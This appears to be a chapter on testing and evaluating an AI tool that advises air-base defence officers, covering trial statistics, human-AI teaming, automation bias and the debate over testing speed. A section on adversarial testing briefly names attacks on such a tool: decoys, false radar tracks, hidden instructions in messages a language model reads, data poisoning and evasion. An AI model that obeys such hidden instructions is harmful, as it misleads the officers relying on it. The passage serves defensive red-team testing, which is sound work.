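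The Pentagon had already asked companies for a testing tool in March. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) quotes the solicitation for this programme, MYSTIC DEPOT, which the Defense Innovation Unit runs with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The tool, an evaluation harness, is software that gives different AI systems the same tasks and scores their answers in the same way. The agencies wanted it to work on classified networks, simulate failing communications and attack the AI automatically. They also wanted it to test whether people and AI together do better than either does alone, a requirement Peck (2026) highlights in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*. The harness would make testing faster, but the solicitation does not oblige any programme to use it.

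### Defining the task and the failures

Suppose an air force wants a tool to advise the staff who defend an airbase. The tool uses radar data and a list of available fighters and missile batteries to give an officer a ranked set of plans for responding to an attack.

Testers first write down the limits for testing the system. They might permit its use against up to 20 incoming aircraft or missiles, with radar data no more than ten seconds old, and rule out its use for planning strikes. Within those limits, the enemy may send aircraft, cruise missiles or both, in clear or cloudy weather, with or without jamming, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 conditions.

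They also decide what counts as a serious failure before seeing any results. Such a failure might be a top-ranked plan that fires on a friendly aircraft, leaves the base undefended or relies on a weapon that can't reach its target. Otherwise, a disappointing result may tempt the people running the programme to reclassify serious failures as minor. Writing the definition can reveal that commanders and developers disagree about the tool's purpose, but it provides no evidence that the tool works.

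### Hidden data and past cases

The tool must be tested on cases that neither it nor its developers have seen. Dividing recorded data at random does not guarantee this. If a two-hour exercise supplies 7,200 one-second snapshots and a random half go into training, nearly every test snapshot will closely resemble one from training. Testers should withhold whole exercises, preferably from a different base or year. For a language model, they also need unpublished scenarios, since its training data may include accounts of well-known battles. A high score on withheld cases is evidence that the tool has done more than memorize its training examples, but it does not guarantee that the tool will work against an enemy who behaves unlike any in the records.

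Testers can replay past exercises and alerts, giving the tool only the information that the staff had at each moment. This can expose plans that don't account for fuel, weather or the position of friendly aircraft. Suppose the tool's plan matches the staff's decision in 140 of 200 cases. In the other 60, testers know what happened after the staff's decision but not what would have happened under the tool's plan. The 140 matches aren't necessarily successes, because the staff's decision may also have been wrong. Experienced officers can judge the plans in the 60 cases where they differ, ideally without knowing which came from the tool.

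### Changing the simulator's assumptions

A simulator can play out the plans that nobody tried, but which plan does best may depend on its assumptions.

For example, ten cruise missiles are approaching the base, which has 20 interceptor missiles. Under Plan A, the base fires one interceptor at each cruise missile and keeps ten in reserve. Under Plan B, it fires two at each and has none left. Each interceptor has a chance p of hitting, and a second group of ten cruise missiles follows with probability q. The expected number of cruise missiles that get through is

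Plan A: 10(1 − p) + 10q(1 − p)

Plan B: 10(1 − p)² + 10q

Plan B is better only when q is less than 1 − p, the chance that an interceptor misses. If the staff put the chance of a second attack at 30 per cent, Plan A is better when interceptors hit 80 per cent of the time, but Plan B is better when they hit only 60 per cent of the time. A tool that firmly recommends Plan A therefore relies on a hit rate that its designers may know only from tests, and the Sparrow's record shows how far such a rate can fall in combat.

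Testers can run both plans across a range of values for p and q to see where the advice changes. They could then require the tool to display the assumption that matters most, so that the officer can question it. But this method can't reveal an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as a warning that reaches one missile battery too late.

### Letting an opponent attack the tool

Skilled opponents should try to make the tool fail, using both tactical and technical attacks. An experienced pilot might send cheap decoys to make it waste interceptors. A programmer might feed it false radar tracks or, if it contains a language model, hide instructions in a message it reads. DoD Manual 5000.101 already calls for tests against data poisoning, which corrupts the data an AI system learns from or is tested on, and evasion, which fools a trained system into giving a wrong answer.

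These attacks show how the tool can fail, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. The opponents choose their attempts to cause trouble, so 8 successes in 100 attempts does not mean that the tool will ordinarily fail 8 per cent of the time.

Two teams can test the system separately to estimate roughly how many faults remain. If one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 are still hidden. This method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious ones, so the estimate tends to be too low.

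### How many trials are enough

Attacks look for weaknesses, but estimating a failure rate requires cases that represent normal use. If the tool fails in a proportion p of such cases, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough clean trials to make this chance 5 per cent or less:

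n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

| Claim to support with 95 per cent confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Failure rate below 1% in each of 12 conditions | 3,588 |

The last figure is 12 × 299. Spreading 299 trials evenly over the 12 conditions would give about 25 in each, and 25 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 11 per cent in that condition. A tool could do well overall and still fail one time in ten under jamming. The calculation is a one-sided version of the one applied to Falco's five wins.

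A good tool can easily fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure if they plan for 473 trials instead. They must choose the rule beforehand, because adding trials after each failure gives a bad tool extra chances to pass.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers write 30 basic scenarios and make ten versions of each by moving the attackers a few miles. They have 300 trials, but a tool that mishandles one version will probably mishandle the other nine. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

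n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of versions per scenario and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and a clean record supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent. If every version gives the same result, testers really have 30 trials and can claim only a rate below about 10 per cent. Asking a language model the same question 300 times has a similar weakness. It measures how consistent the model is on that question and provides almost no information about other questions.

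### People alone, software alone, and both together

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI system may not match its performance in operations. In Singh's (2025) experiments on finding improvised bombs, changing only how people fitted into a human-AI system significantly changed the results, although the AI's technical performance stayed the same. Even enlarging the map without changing the density of bombs had large effects on how some arrangements of people and AI compared with others.

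Exercises should therefore compare officers without the tool, the tool by itself, and officers using it, on cases of similar difficulty. Half the crews should start with the tool, to avoid the practice effect that may have favoured the software in the first DASH round. If officers without the tool make sound decisions 70 per cent of the time, testers need roughly 290 cases in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 80 per cent. Detecting a rise to 90 per cent would take about 60 in each group. Several decisions by the same crew provide less evidence than the same number by different crews, for the same reason that similar scenarios provide less evidence than varied ones.

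An average can hide what happens when the tool is wrong. These invented results come from 200 cases, 40 of which the testers chose because the tool gets them wrong:

| Cases | Sound decisions by officers alone | By the tool alone | By officers with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is right (160) | 112 | 160 | 150 |
| Tool is wrong (40) | 28 | 0 | 12 |
| All (200) | 140 (70%) | 160 (80%) | 162 (81%) |

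Officers who use the tool make the most sound decisions overall. But in the 40 cases where the tool is wrong, its bad advice reduces the number of sound decisions they make from 28 to 12.

The comparison also depends on how often the tool errs. If officers keep the same habits and the tool is wrong in a proportion w of cases, their success rate with it is

0.9375(1 − w) + 0.30w

If the tool had an error rate of 5 per cent, officers using it would succeed 91 per cent of the time, better than officers alone but worse than the tool alone, at 95 per cent. Officers using the tool would do better than either alone only if its error rate were between about 17 and 37 per cent. Above that range, officers would do better without it. An enemy who learned how to fool the tool could push its error rate above 37 per cent without the staff noticing.

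It can be worth keeping officers in the decision even when they lower average performance, because they may prevent the worst errors or take legal responsibility for using force. Testers should therefore record how serious each mistake is as well as how many there are.

### Planting wrong recommendations

The 16 lost decisions measure automation bias. If the tool rarely makes mistakes on its own, testers can replace some of its recommendations with wrong ones and compare how often officers err on those cases with and without the advice. In the example, officers make 12 errors in 40 cases by themselves and 28 with the bad advice, an increase from 30 to 70 per cent. Counting only how often they accept bad advice would exaggerate the bias, since they would have made some of the same mistakes anyway. Testers also need to count how often officers reject good advice, because training them not to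 accept every recommendation may lead them to distrust all of the tool's advice.

Planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones. An officer will easily catch a plan that sends a fighter to the wrong continent, but may miss one that relies on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Planted errors should also be rare, because if a third of the recommendations are wrong, officers will soon start checking everything, which they wouldn't do with a tool that seems reliable. At a rate of 2 per cent, though, an officer has to work through 500 cases to meet ten planted errors, so testers need many officers to get a precise result. The exercise shouldn't reveal after every case whether the tool was right, because officers in war would learn this much later or never.

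Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people's knowledge of AI affects their reliance on it. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national-security identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

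The participants were members of the public making quick identifications, so the size of the effect may be different for officers who plan air defence. The pattern still suggests that a short introductory course could make users trust the tool more without teaching them when to doubt it. Testers should give officers the same training they will receive in service and record what each officer already knows about AI.

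Exercises should also include situations outside the tool's limits. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) stresses testing whether people and AI can together cope with abnormal events that the AI may not be able to handle. For the airbase tool, testers could delay the radar data by 30 seconds when the permitted limit is ten. Ideally, the tool would give a warning and the staff would return to their manual procedures. Exercises can measure such behaviour directly, but the participants know that they face no real missiles.

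### Running it silently beside a real staff

Before anyone relies on the tool, testers can connect it to live data and record its recommendations without showing them to the staff. This exposes data problems that a tidy test set leaves out, such as missing entries, duplicate radar tracks and late messages. It also keeps bad advice from influencing real decisions.

The same secrecy prevents testers from learning how officers would react to the advice. Peacetime data are also very uneven. A staff that handles 20 alerts a day will produce 1,800 cases in three months, but perhaps only two will involve jamming. If the tool handles both correctly, its failure rate under jamming could still be as high as 78 per cent.

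### Monitoring and retesting

Once the tool is in use, its error rate can change even if nobody alters the software. The enemy may introduce a new missile, or a repaired radar may report distances differently. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires programmes to have a plan for monitoring such changes and criteria that trigger a new test. Test organisations must also support ways of detecting shifts in the data and returning to an earlier version of the software if an update causes problems.

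Testers should monitor the officers too. If officers rejected 10 per cent of recommendations in the exercises and now reject 2 per cent, the tool may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking. Planting a few wrong recommendations in regular training sessions would help testers tell which has happened. Doing so during real operations would be too dangerous.

The evidence from 3,588 clean trials applies only to the version that completed them, so each update needs more testing. Testers can rerun the stored cases automatically and ask experts to examine only the recommendations that have changed. If 5 per cent change, the experts have about 180 plans to judge, which takes 15 hours at five minutes each. But developers may learn the stored cases over time and adjust the tool to pass them, so each round also needs some new cases.

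Rerunning the software-only tests cannot show how officers will respond to an update. If a new version gives the same recommendations but explains them more fluently, its score will be the same, but officers might accept more of its mistakes. Officers therefore need to be tested again with planted errors whenever the explanations or the display change.

### The dispute over speed

Hegseth argues that AI should be adopted faster because delay is also dangerous. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that the department would treat barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks". An airbase tool that could stop a missile protects nobody until it is approved. Critics of slow testing can also fairly point to the F-35's simulator, which arrived six years late while the Pentagon kept buying the aircraft.

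Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that cutting DOT&E "will cost service members' lives" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Former defence officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the cut could speed up fielding but remove independent oversight.

Which side is right about a particular tool depends partly on how quickly its users would discover a fault. Suppose the airbase tool has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden fault, and that it saves two lives a month if it is sound but causes ten deaths a month if it is faulty. Three months of testing would find the fault. Using the tool immediately saves an expected 0.8 lives a month (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10). Using it only if it passes the tests saves none for three months and an expected 1.8 a month after that (0.9 × 2), so after six months waiting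 has saved more lives in total. But if users would notice the fault within a month and switch the tool off, immediate use would save about four more lives than waiting.

The argument for speed is therefore strong for software whose errors show up quickly and do little damage, such as a tool that summarises supply reports. It is much weaker for target recommendations, because a strike can destroy the evidence that the target was wrong. Without tests, the estimate of a 10 per cent chance of a fault would also be a guess.

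Several proposals aim to speed up testing rather than reduce it. The National Academies recommended continuous testing to the Air Force in 2023. Probasco, Toner and colleagues at Georgetown argued in *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) for clearly defining the scope within which commanders may use such tools. An air force could then release the airbase tool for clear weather after 299 clean trials in each clear-weather condition, while tests in cloud continue. This works only if officers obey the limits in an emergency, when they will be most tempted to ignore them. CNAS recommends adapting the safety rules for tests, since a crash of an uncrewed aircraft doesn't put a crew at risk.

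Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed. But they argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators come to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then bypass it. They add that the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, which suggests that waiving rules was not enough to produce working systems. In May, the number of companies that could supply AI to the Pentagon's most secret networks rose from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or equipment for evaluation.

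The 30-day deadline for new models would affect the crew exercises most. At one minute per case, a computer could run the 3,588 trials in 60 hours, and a few experts could score the plans in about 300 hours between them. Ten crews working through the same number of cases at an hour each would need 45 working days. A programme short of time would probably keep the computer runs and drop the exercises. It would then have a precise failure rate for the software but no measurement of how often officers follow its mistakes.
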